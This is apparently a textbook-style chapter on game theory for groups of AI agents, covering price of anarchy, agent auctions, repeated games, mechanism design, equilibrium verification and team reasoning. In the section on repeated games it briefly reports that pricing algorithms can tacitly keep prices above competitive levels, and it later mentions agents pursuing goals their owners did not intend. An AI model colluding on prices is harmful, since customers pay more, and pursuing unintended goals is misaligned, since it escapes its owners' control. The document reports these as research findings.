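Game theorists usually explain what a group does without treating the group as an agent. They list the members, the actions open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. Then they find the equilibria and compare the payoffs there with the best the members could have achieved together. On this view, "collective rationality" doesn't refer to an ability the group has beyond those of its members. A group is collectively irrational when its outcome is inefficient even though each member chose sensibly, meaning that together they could have done better.

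The two agents that flood a shared data service show the appeal of this approach. Anyone who treats the pair as one agent has to say that it made a mistake, although neither agent did. The payoffs explain the result and show that it would change if flooding had a lower payoff than restraint. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, concludes that making each AI system reliable is not enough to avoid all the risks.

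An individualist can also argue that even someone who believes in group agents needs an account of the members' incentives. List and Pettit's company needs managers who report honestly and carry out decisions they voted against, and whether they do so depends partly on what they stand to gain.

Economic theory describes people imperfectly and may describe machines better. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, observe that AI researchers are in effect trying to build the perfectly rational agent of economics, a synthetic species they call *machina economicus*. If the researchers come close enough, theories about how to design markets and other institutions may suit AI agents better than they suit people. The argument depends on that success, and it predates today's language models, which learn from human writing and can pick up human inconsistencies.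 Still, Tak and colleagues found that models that reason before answering satisfy the expected-utility conditions more often, which suggests that near-rational agents are becoming easier to build.

### The price of anarchy

Suppose many AI agents send data between two sites over two links. The wide link always takes one second. The narrow link takes x seconds, where x is the share of the traffic that uses it. Since the narrow link never takes longer than a second, and takes less if anyone stays off it, every agent uses it. All the traffic then takes one second.

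A planner could lower the average time by sending half the traffic over each link. Traffic on the wide link would take one second and traffic on the narrow link half a second, for an average of 0.75 seconds. If a share x of the traffic takes the narrow link, the average time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. The price of anarchy is the average time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average time, here 1 ÷ 0.75 = 4/3. The economist Arthur Pigou described a version of this example with roads in 1920.

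Adding a link to a network can slow everyone down. Suppose two routes each have one wide link and one narrow link, in opposite orders. The traffic splits evenly, and each route takes 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 seconds. An engineer then joins the midpoints with a link that takes no time to cross. Every agent can now take the narrow link from the start, cross over, and take the narrow link to the destination. This is never slower than the old routes, so all of them do it, and every journey takes two seconds. The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this paradox in 1968. We can predict the delay by working out each agent's best choice, but judging the group by its equipment would lead us to expect an improvement.

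Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if the delay on every link rises in a straight line with traffic, the price of anarchy is never higher than the 4/3 in these two examples, however large the network. With other kinds of delay there is no such limit, but the total delay under selfish routing still never exceeds the total delay of routing twice as much traffic optimally.

The same measure applies to markets where AI agents compete for work. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where agents bid to answer each user's prompt. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so agents bid less than their value to keep a profit. If the best agent for a prompt bids so far below its value that a weaker rival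 outbids it, some value is lost. Here the measure is the value achieved at equilibrium divided by the best possible value, so a perfect score is 1 and lower is worse.

In the worst case, such an auction achieves only 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, or about 63 per cent. The guarantee improves when agents compete closely. If at least two agents always value the prompt at no less than a fraction α of the average top value, the auction achieves at least (1 − 1/e) + α/e of the best possible value, which is about 82 per cent when α is one half.

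Trivedi and colleagues then simulated a market of 110 language models, using the models' recorded scores on more than 30,000 prompts. At a typical equilibrium, the market achieved 99.2 per cent of the best possible value. At an approximate equilibrium chosen to be as wasteful as possible, it achieved 98.8 per cent. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average on that type achieved only 89.4 per cent. The auction did better because each bidder had an estimate of its own value for the particular prompt, not just an average for the type. As the theory predicts, more value was lost when competition was weaker. In markets of four models, the wasteful equilibrium lost 0.4 per cent of the value when the models were similar, but 5.1 per cent when one strong generalist faced three weak specialists.

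This case is encouraging for an individualist because the group did nearly as well as it could, even though no bidder was trying to serve it. But an algorithm worked out the bids, so the simulation shows how a market of near-optimal bidders would perform. Language models that chose their own bids might do worse.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Agents that meet again can reward and punish each other. In the data-service game, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. Suppose both agents follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". The discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to this one. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

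An agent that always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If δ is 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5, so neither agent gains by defecting. If δ is 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.67, and the arrangement collapses. For any prisoner's dilemma the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the lone defector's payoff, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and P is the payoff from mutual defection.

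The threat to defect for ever is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the agent that punishes has no reason to relent. But the threat works only if each agent sees what the other did, remembers it, and expects to meet the other again. An AI agent that a firm starts up for one task and then shuts down may do none of these things. The long-run player is then the firm, which has a reputation to protect and can instruct each new agent to protect it.

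A group that cooperates may gain at other people's expense. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites evidence that pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating. If we count only their profits, the sellers in such a market score well on group efficiency, even though their customers pay higher prices.

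### Following a shared signal

Agents can also coordinate by following a signal from outside the game. Suppose two agents share a machine. Each can run a small job or a large one, but two large jobs at once crash the machine.

| | Second agent runs a small job | Second agent runs a large job |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent runs a small job** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First agent runs a large job** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

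The game has two equilibria without randomness. In each, one agent runs a large job and the other a small one, for a total of 9. In another equilibrium, each agent runs a large job with probability 1/3, and the expected total is about 9.3.

The agents could also have a scheduler that picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each agent only its own part. An agent told to run a large job knows that the other will run a small one, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent told to run a small job knows that the other is equally likely to run either size, so it gets an average of 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both agents therefore obey, and the expected total is 10, more than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game.

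The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Traffic lights work in a similar way. The scheduler can't enforce its advice, but it doesn't need to, because each agent does best by following it. But the scheduler can't get the pair to the best total of 12, because an agent that was sure the other would run a small job would run a large one.

Someone who believes in group agents might say that the scheduler has turned the two agents into one. An individualist will reply that both agents are still maximising their own payoffs and have simply received useful information.

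### Changing the rules

The tools so far apply to games whose rules are already fixed. Mechanism design is the search for rules under which self-interested agents will produce a desired result. In the data-service game, the provider could charge 3 points for flooding. A lone defector would then get 2 instead of 5, and two defectors would each get −2 instead of 1. Cooperation would earn more points whatever the other agent did. In the routing example, the narrow link could carry a toll that agents dislike as much as half a second of delay. They would then spread out until x + 1/2 = 1, which gives the planner's even split.

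A designer often lacks the information needed to set such a charge, and so must give agents a reason to reveal it. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that an auction can do this if the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent values a prompt at 8 cents. If the highest rival bid is 5 cents, the agent wins by bidding 8 and pays 5. A lower bid would not reduce the price and might lose the auction. If the highest rival bid is 9 cents, the agent could win only by paying more than the prompt is worth to it. Bidding its true value is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others bid, and the prompt goes to the agent that values it most.

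Second-price auctions encourage honest bidding, but Trivedi and colleagues point out that bidders have to trust the platform to report the second-highest bid truthfully, and that the format is vulnerable to collusion. They argue that when competition is close, the simpler first-price auction captures most of the value. A platform can improve the first-price auction by entering its own model, which acts as a minimum price, or by removing weak models before bidding starts, though this risks removing the best one.

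A charge influences an AI agent only if its training or instructions make it avoid charges, or if the firm that pays them responds by changing the agent's behaviour. But with AI agents, designers can write both the rules of the market and the instructions of the participants, which they could never do with people. Parkes and Wellman expected the rules for an economy of AI agents to look quite different from those we have made for ourselves.

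### Checking a system before it runs

A designer who has chosen the rules will want to know what they lead to. Engineers use model checking to search every possible run of a program for errors. For a group of self-interested agents, this test is too strict, because some possible runs involve choices that no sensible agent would make. Rational verification checks only the runs that could occur if the agents play an equilibrium. The user describes the system, each agent's goal and a property of interest, and the computer checks whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them.

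Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, built EVE, a tool that checks what happens in a game's equilibria. One of their examples is a set of servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server is either answering clients or exchanging updates with the others, which engineers call gossiping. Each server's goal is to keep returning to gossip for ever. The researchers used EVE to show that in every equilibrium, at least one server also keeps returning to answer clients for ever.

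With six servers, the two checks took about eleven and six minutes on a desktop computer. With seven, neither finished within two hours. Each extra server doubles the number of states, and in the general problem the time needed can grow even faster, as an exponential of an exponential. If there are more than two agents and they can't see everything that happens, no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Gutierrez (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, calls this complexity a key barrier to wider use.

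Another difficulty is that language models are usually not deterministic. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) notes that researchers in formal verification strongly prefer deterministic systems and agents. It therefore studies systems that involve chance and run for a limited number of steps, in which a Nash equilibrium always exists.

In some other games no fully rational response exists, at least under stricter definitions of equilibrium that rule out empty threats. It is then trivially true that every rational response has a given property, so the designer learns nothing from checking it. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, proposes checking instead whether every response that is as rational as possible has the property.

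For now, practical work with language models uses lighter methods. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had used formal verification to check whether negotiating language models keep to a protocol. The paper's software instead checks individual messages against fixed rules while the agents negotiate. These checks can catch a violation when it happens but can't prove in advance that none will occur.

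### Estimating the game from real runs

Verification requires a full description of the game, and nobody can write one for a group of language models. The payoff from giving a negotiating agent one set of instructions rather than another depends on thousands of messages. Empirical game-theoretic analysis avoids this problem by measuring the payoffs.

A researcher picks a few strategies, such as different models or different instructions, and runs every combination of them many times. The average results fill in a payoff table. The researcher treats the table like any other game and solves for its equilibria, then searches for a new strategy that would do better against an equilibrium. If the search finds one, the researcher adds it to the table, runs the new combinations and solves the game again. The process ends when the search finds nothing better.

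The number of combinations grows quickly. Five agents that can each use any of four sets of instructions have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, as copies of one model are, only the number using each set matters, which leaves 56 combinations. Measurement error is also manageable. If every average is within 0.2 points of the true payoff, then at an equilibrium of the estimated table no agent could raise its true payoff by more than 0.4 points by switching to another strategy in the table. The table doesn't include payoffs for untested strategies, so the method's conclusions are only as good as the search for new strategies.

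Trivedi and colleagues come close to this method, because they estimated each model's value for a prompt from real scores and then solved for the equilibrium. A fuller version would also have the language models place the bids.

### Agents that misjudge small differences

Equilibrium analysis usually assumes that an agent notices any gain, however small. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, relax this assumption. They study how agents sort themselves into teams when each agent cares only about who is on its own team. Agent i has ε-rational preferences if, for any two teams S and T that it could belong to,

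vᵢ(S) > vᵢ(T) + ε implies that agent i prefers S to T,

where vᵢ is the agent's equal share of the team's value. The agent reliably picks the better team when the difference is more than ε, but may get closer comparisons wrong. A perfectly rational agent has an ε of zero.

Guo and colleagues estimated ε at 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3, on a scale where the best possible team would be worth a little under 1. Their theorem guarantees a stable division into teams only when ε is below about 0.04, so it does not apply to any of these models. All three models date from early 2024. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to be more consistent but leave testing this to later work, so these figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

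Guo and colleagues also let six agents form teams to answer questions, and counted a division into teams as stable if no agent wanted to move. When asked directly for their preferences, the agents reached a stable division in 41.8 per cent of trials. That rose to 58.4 per cent when they reasoned step by step, and to 73.2 per cent when the prompt told them to compare skills, coordination costs and their likely share. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than optimal choice, because an agent that always prefers the wrong team will still stay in it.

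However, under the formula that Guo and colleagues use for a team's value, a GPT-4 agent gets about 0.57 by working alone and at most about 0.19 as one of a pair. For all six agents the gap is wider than any of the estimates of ε, so agents that fitted the definition would always have worked alone. But the teams had about two members on average. The 73.2 per cent therefore measures how often the agents said they were content, and doesn't show that they were pursuing the payoffs in the model. The definition is still a useful way to allow for imperfect agents, but this experiment is weak evidence that it describes language models.

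### Can anyone find the equilibrium?

Computer scientists have shown that finding a Nash equilibrium is probably intractable for large games, even with only two players. If a powerful computer can't find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, it is hard to see why a group of agents would reach one.

The proof concerns the hardest games, and many real games are easier. Trivedi and colleagues found approximate equilibria for 110 bidders by having each simulated bidder repeatedly adjust to the others. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria once the payoff table is written out, and some simple learning rules lead to them. For example, if each agent keeps shifting towards actions that would have earned it more in the past, the overall pattern of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, even though no agent has solved the game. These results give less reason to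 expect an equilibrium when several agents meet once to do something unfamiliar than when they play many times.

### Do language models have payoffs at all?

A game-theoretic model has to specify each player's payoffs, but no one has written a utility function for a language model. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that these models can look irrational because researchers evaluate them by measures other than the ones they were trained on. For example, a model that loses money in an experimental game may not have been trained to maximize its winnings.

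One reply is to treat the people or firms behind the agents as the players. A firm that chooses instructions for its purchasing agent wants low prices, and the payoff table can record the prices the firm pays without assuming anything about the model's preferences. This works well when each agent acts for somebody, but it is less helpful if the agents start to pursue something their owners did not intend.

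Kang instead replies that agents can reach an equilibrium without maximising expected utility. Kang accepts the evidence that language models choose more like noisy samplers than like maximisers. Suppose each agent in a repeated game has beliefs about the others' strategies, draws one possibility at random in proportion to how likely it seems, and plays the best response to it. At first the agent's choices vary a lot. As it sees more of the others' behaviour, its beliefs settle on strategies that predict this behaviour well, and almost every draw leads to nearly the best action. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

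The proof assumes that each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to what the others are really doing, and it excludes certain games, such as rock-paper-scissors. The agent also still needs payoffs to work out its best response to each draw. Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games, and the results matched the predictions. But the successful agents followed a sampling procedure that Kang had built around the model. Kang also cites many studies in which ordinary models that are simply prompted to play fail to reach an equilibrium.

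### Which equilibrium will the group reach?

Even ideal agents may face several equilibria. In the repeated data-service game with δ at 0.6, cooperating until the other defects is an equilibrium, and so is defecting in every round. The folk theorem implies that if the players are patient enough, almost any set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against hostile opponents is an equilibrium outcome. Equilibrium analysis therefore predicts very little in such games.

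Individualists can answer that a designer often doesn't need to know which equilibrium will occur. The price of anarchy bounds how inefficient the worst one can be, and rational verification can show that a property holds in all of them. In the market of 110 models, the typical and the most wasteful equilibrium differed by less than half a percentage point. Where the differences are large, a designer can add a signal like the scheduler's or change the rules to remove the bad equilibria.

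That is a good answer for someone who controls the game, but it doesn't help the agents inside it decide what to do. In the Hi-Lo game, two agents have identical payoffs and one equilibrium is plainly better for both. Yet each agent's best response depends on what it expects the other to do, and the standard theory gives neither agent a reason to expect the other to make the better choice.

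## The view that groups need concepts of their own

Suppose two AI agents must each choose a file format, High or Low, without consulting each other. If both pick High, each finishes two files. If both pick Low, each finishes one. If they pick differently, neither finishes any.

| | Second agent picks High | Second agent picks Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent picks Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

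This is a Hi-Lo game. People who think groups need their own concepts see the standard theory's failure to recommend High as the clearest sign that the theory leaves something out.

### Why best replies do not lead to High

Let q be the probability the first agent assigns to the second picking High. High is then worth 2q to the first agent and Low is worth 1 − q, so it should pick High if q is above 1/3. But the second agent is in the same position, and will pick High only if it thinks the first is likely enough to do so. Knowing that both are rational doesn't settle what either should expect, because two rational agents that expected Low from each other would both pick Low, and neither could do better by switching alone.

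*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) reports, however, that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in experiments, even when the options have neutral labels.

An agent with no evidence about the other might treat its two choices as equally likely, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low an expected payoff of 0.5. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this argument fallacious. If it were sound, the other agent would also follow it and be certain to pick High, so the two choices would not be equally likely. The argument still leads to the right choice, and it may describe how imperfect reasoners make that choice. In one family of models, the simplest players choose at random, players at the next level choose the best reply to them, and so on, so everyone above the bottom level picks High.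 But it would be odd if only imperfect reasoners could solve such an easy game.

Harsanyi and the game theorist Reinhard Selten added to the standard theory the principle that when one equilibrium is better for every player than all the others, rational players choose it. They admitted that the principle was a stopgap, since it gives the right answer without a reason for it. It is also less convincing in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the one hunting hares gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares together are both stable equilibria, but hunting the stag is the better choice only if the probability that the other hunter will do the same is more than 7/8.

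Robert Aumann argued that even a promise to hunt the stag would not help. Each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag, whatever it plans to do itself, so it would make the promise even if it didn't mean to keep it. This argument persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the principle. The argument doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, because an agent that planned to pick Low would want the other to pick Low too, and so would have no reason to promise High. But this only shows that a message would solve the problem, and the agents in Hi-Lo can't send one.

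### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that the players are asking the wrong question. Instead of "what should I do?", each can ask "what should we do?", find the best combination of actions and do its own part in it. Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument with four premises:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, meaning that each thinks of the group as a single unit pursuing a single objective.
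3. It is common knowledge that every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one particular combination of actions, and no other, achieves this.

The conclusion is that I should do my part in that combination. In Hi-Lo, each agent gets 2 if both pick High, 1 if both pick Low, and 0 if their choices differ, so both pick High. Neither has to start by predicting what the other will choose, because each works out which pair of actions is best rather than how to reply to the other's action.

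If the group has only one member, the four premises describe ordinary individual reasoning. Gold and Sugden therefore treat the standard theory as a special case of theirs. They keep its idea that a rational agent picks the best means to its ends, but drop the assumption that the agent must be an individual.

Whether a group is an agent in List and Pettit's sense depends on how it is organised, whereas Bacharach and Sugden's teams depend on how their members reason. Two agents that have never exchanged a message can therefore form a team.

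### Why caring about the others is not enough

Team reasoning differs from altruism, as Hi-Lo shows. Both agents get the same payoff in every outcome, so the table stays the same however much weight each gives to the other's payoff, and two perfect altruists would be as stuck as two egoists.

In the prisoner's dilemma the answer depends on the payoffs. Gold and Sugden use a version in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. If each player tries to maximise the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation scores 8, mutual defection 6 and a mixture 5. The game is then much like Hi-Lo, with two equilibria and no reason to expect the better one. In the data-service game, however, the totals are 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a mixture and 2 for mutual defection. An agent that cares about the total should therefore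 cooperate whatever the other does, so Gold and Colman are mistaken when they write that equal concern turns a game with these payoffs into Hi-Lo too.

The economist Ken Binmore objects that cooperating in a true prisoner's dilemma can never be rational, because the payoffs already include everything a player cares about and defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs show what each player wants when it acts as an individual. A player that thinks of the pair as the agent has a different objective, so Binmore's argument doesn't apply to it. The reply is consistent, but it makes the case for cooperation depend on whether the players think that way. Hi-Lo is better evidence for team reasoning because Binmore's kind of argument can't settle which option to choose there.

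### When the other agent may not be a team reasoner

Bacharach thought that some people see the prisoner's dilemma as a problem "for us" and others as a problem "for me", much as people see either a duck or a rabbit in the same drawing. Gold and Sugden cite evidence that 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play once, anonymously, for money. This evidence fits Bacharach's idea but doesn't prove it.

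A team reasoner should allow for the chance that the other player isn't one. Let ω be the probability that any given player reasons as a team member, and suppose that anyone who doesn't will defect. In Gold and Sugden's version of the game, if team reasoners cooperate, the pair's expected average payoff is

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 4ω² − 2ω + 6.

If they defect, it is 6. Cooperating is therefore better for the pair only if ω is above 1/2.

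In the data-service game the result is more extreme, because one cooperator and one defector together earn more than two defectors. If the objective is the pair's total, a team reasoner should cooperate even when it is certain that the other agent will defect, which leaves it with nothing while the other gets 5. Bacharach's theory allows this, but Sugden's does not, because it says that people reason as a team only for mutual benefit and only when they have reason to believe that the others will do so too.

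For AI agents that act for different owners, Sugden's condition is the safer one. A firm would not want its purchasing agent to hand the whole surplus to a rival because doing so raised the two firms' total. But Sugden's later work accepts any convention that makes everyone better off than they could guarantee on their own, so the theory no longer singles out High in Hi-Lo, which was part of its appeal. An agent in Hi-Lo can guarantee itself an average of 2/3 by picking High a third of the time, so the theory also accepts a convention of picking Low, which gives each agent 1.

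Theorists disagree about whether rationality ever requires an agent to identify with a group. Bacharach considered identification a matter of psychology, and Sugden considered it a choice that an agent may make but need not. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should say which unit ought to act. Gold and Colman doubt that it can, because judging whether to join a group requires a goal, which must already belong to either the individual or the group. They think an argument for joining would have to come from ethics. In groups of AI agents, developers can settle part of the question by instructing or training an agent to pursue the team's objective, but the developers then need their own reasons for choosing one team over another.

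### Reasoning about one's own copies

Exact copies can reach High in another way. If they receive the same input and use no randomness, they always make the same choice, so only High-High and Low-Low are possible, and a copy that knows this should pick High.

Gold and Colman say that most decision theorists reject such evidential reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, because it mistakes correlation for causation. The objection is weaker in Hi-Lo, where High is the best reply to a copy that picks High. But a copy that reasons only about causes may still pick Low. If it expects to pick Low, it will expect its twin to do the same, and Low will then be its best reply. To rule out Low, it has to treat the two choices as one decision. That is more reasonable for copies than for two people who merely resemble each other, because the same program produces both copies' choices.

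But treating the choices as one doesn't always help. Suppose two copies get 1 each if they take different tasks and nothing if they take the same one. Identical copies without randomness always take the same task. If each independently picks the first task with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If they are numbered one and two, the shared policy "take the first task if you are number one, otherwise take the second" always succeeds. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* (2022) makes the same point that agents sharing a strategy need not behave identically, because the strategy responds to the situation each is in.

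The argument from copying also weakens as the agents become less alike. Two copies with slightly different prompts may choose differently, and there is even less reason to expect two different models to make the same choice. Team reasoning requires only that the agents identify with the same group and know that they do, however different they are.

### Joint intentions and shared plans

Engineers who built teams of software agents adopted group concepts for a more practical reason. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and coordinate by obeying signs, but only the drivers in the convoy are working together. The convoy seems more like a single agent with its own goals and intentions.

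*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines when a group is jointly committed to a goal. Roughly, the members mutually believe that they haven't achieved the goal yet and that all of them want to. They remain committed until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that they can't, or that it no longer matters. A belief is mutual if everyone holds it, everyone believes that everyone holds it, and so on.

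This definition matters most when one member learns something that the others don't know. Suppose three coding agents are moving a program to a new database, and one discovers that the supplier is about to withdraw the database. An agent with only a goal of its own would stop work, and the other two might carry on for hours. A jointly committed agent may also stop, but it has to tell the others why. Levesque and colleagues could thus derive from the definition what team members will often need to tell one another. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, notes that the aim was a model that programmers could implement and that would keep working when conditions and beliefs change.

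Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans also describes how members coordinate their parts of a task. The members agree on a way to do the task, though they may not have worked out every detail at first. For each part, a member or subgroup intends to do it, and the other members intend that they succeed. An agent copying the data doesn't need to know how its partner is rewriting the code. But because it intends that the partner succeed, it won't take the server down while the partner is running tests.

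In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Gal and Grosz (2022) write that a shared overall goal defines collaboration in these models. A self-driving car and the pedestrians around it have to coordinate, but they aren't a team. Gal and Grosz also report that researchers learned early on that designers have to build in the ability to collaborate from the start and can't add it later. Language models may be an exception, since they learn from text in which people often work together.

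None of these concepts shows that group intentions are anything more than individual attitudes. Levesque and colleagues defined joint commitment in the same logical language as individual commitment, so a joint commitment is a pattern of individual beliefs and goals. The philosopher John Searle disagrees, holding that an intention of the form "we intend" exists in individual heads but can't be reduced to intentions of the form "I intend". The plainest evidence for his view comes from cases such as the one in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007), where two people travel to Edinburgh together, and one checks the train times while the other buys the tickets. Both actions seem to result from a single intention that is "ours". An engineer can leave this dispute open, because a program needs conditions it can check, and Levesque and colleagues' definition provides them.

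### Weighing joint benefit against joint loss

Other researchers tried to change how each agent values its actions. Jennings, in *Towards a Cooperation Knowledge Level For Collaborative Problem Solving*, called individual rationality inappropriate for joint problem solving and asked for a "team rationality". Jennings and Campos, in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*, then described agents that keep their autonomy but also support the wider system. Their principle of social rationality permits a member to perform an action if the combined benefit to the member and the society is greater than the combined loss.

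Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, turned this into a formula. Agent i chooses the action a with the highest value of

Wᵢ(a) = λᵢuᵢ(a) + λₛ Σ uₖ(a),

where uᵢ is its own utility, the sum covers its estimates of all the other agents' utilities, and the two λs are the weights it gives to itself and to them. They took the weighted sum from Harsanyi's work on group utility.

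The rule was tested in a simulation of a park where several agents each manage a region and have bulldozers for fighting fires. Suppose agent A has a fire and can fight it alone or borrow a bulldozer from B or C. The table gives invented figures for the expected loss of land in hectares.

| | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight alone** | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| **Borrow from B** | 20 | 35 | 10 | 65 |
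| **Borrow from C** | 25 | 10 | 20 | 55 |

Borrowing from C saves A 15 hectares and costs C 10, so the joint benefit is greater than the joint loss. Borrowing from B saves A 20 but costs B 25, so the principle doesn't permit it. The formula gives the same result if A gives itself and the others equal weight. Its values are then −30 for fighting the fire alone, −32.5 for borrowing from B and −27.5 for borrowing from C, so A borrows from C. A would borrow from B if it were selfish, with all the weight on its own utility, and would fight the fire alone if it were selfless.

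Hogg and Jennings ran the simulation with six agents that had one to three bulldozers each. When all six had the same weights, the balanced agents lost the least land overall. Selfish agents did badly when bulldozers were scarce, because they wasted time asking for help that other selfish agents refused. Selfless agents did better than selfish ones, but never asked for help that was available. The balanced agents' success is not surprising, since they were trying to minimise total land loss, which is what Hogg and Jennings measured. The selfless agents' failure is more informative, because an agent that ignores its own losses leaves out part of the group's total.

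In *On being responsible*, David, Sichman and Coelho (1999) object that agents act to achieve goals, not to maximise utility, and that estimating everyone's utility takes too much computation. They propose simpler principles. For example, an agent may adopt another's goal if it knows that one of its own actions will achieve that goal. The objection about computation is serious because Hogg and Jennings themselves aimed at systems of tens of agents, and expected the full calculation to be impractical in most cases with hundreds or thousands.

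The socially rational agent is a weak argument against reduction to individual choice, because it still maximises a utility function, even though that function takes other agents into account. Hogg and Jennings accept that a designer could put all the social considerations into a single function, but they prefer to keep the parts separate so that people can see how the agent reasons. The rule doesn't solve Hi-Lo either, because the weights multiply every payoff in the table by the same number.

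### Taylor's reduction to individual optimisation

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, found a set of rules for individual behaviour that leads a group to the best outcome in games where all the players receive the same payoff, provided that the players can practise first.

In the first practice round everyone acts at random. In each later round, a random number that all can see picks out one player, and the others repeat their last action. The chosen player either repeats its action too or draws a new one at random. It draws a new one with probability

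e^(−α(U − Uₘᵢₙ)),

where U is the payoff in the last round, Uₘᵢₙ is the lowest possible payoff, and α is a positive number that sets how strongly the players hold on to success. The higher the last payoff, the less likely the player is to change anything.

Two players at Low-Low eventually leave it, even though a player that moves to High alone reduces the payoff to zero. In Hi-Lo with α = 3, the chosen player at Low-Low draws again about 5 per cent of the time, and half of those draws give it a different action. The pair therefore leaves Low-Low after about 40 rounds on average, but leaves High-High only after about 800. When the players have mismatched, the next one chosen always draws again, so they soon match. In the long run they spend time in each combination in proportion to e^(αU), which is about 95 per cent of rounds at High-High, 5 per cent at Low-Low and less than 1 per cent in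 a mismatch. Their average payoff is 1.94, and a designer can bring it as close to 2 as desired by making α large enough.

With α = 10, the pair spends more than 99.9 per cent of the time at High-High in the long run, but if it starts at Low-Low, it takes about 44,000 rounds on average to leave.

Taylor's result is a reduction in the sense that no player searches for the best combination or needs to think about the group. But it assumes a common payoff, many practice rounds, a shared random signal that lets only one player change at a time, and players that all follow the same rule. A player that experiments at High-High is also not giving its best reply in that round. Following the rule is close to an equilibrium of the whole series, because no player can gain much when the long-run payoff is already near the maximum. But picking Low in every round is also an equilibrium of the series, so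 the players still need a reason to adopt Taylor's rule instead. Two agents that meet only once also have no practice rounds in which to use it.

The method also fails when payoffs differ. Suppose each agent in the data-service game becomes less likely to change its action as its own payoff rises. Two cooperators get 3 each, but occasionally one will experiment by defecting. The pair can return directly to mutual cooperation only if the defector switches back, but it now gets 5 and is much less likely to switch. The cooperator now gets 0 and soon defects too. Taylor concluded that mutual defection results, and that such games need another approach.

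Myatt and Wallace (2005) found a similar limit in games where each player's payoff has a private part, which depends only on its own action, and a public part that all players share. When players revise their choices one at a time with some noise, their long-run behaviour reflects the private benefits of acting rather than the benefits to everyone. A reduction like Taylor's can therefore fail even when players have most of their payoff in common.

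### Training on a shared reward

AI developers often create the common payoff themselves. In many applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, every agent receives the team's score as its reward. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* points out that assistance games, which model a robot helping a person, also have a common payoff. The robot and the person receive the same payoff, although the robot may have to learn what that payoff is.

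With a shared reward, it becomes hard to say whether the individuals or the team are doing the optimising. Suppose two agents learning Hi-Lo pick High with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Their expected reward is

2p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If training increases p₁ slightly, this reward changes at a rate of 3p₂ − 1. The rate is the same whether we think of the reward as the first agent's or the pair's. So two learners that each adjust their own probability to increase their own reward make the same changes as a single optimiser that adjusts both.

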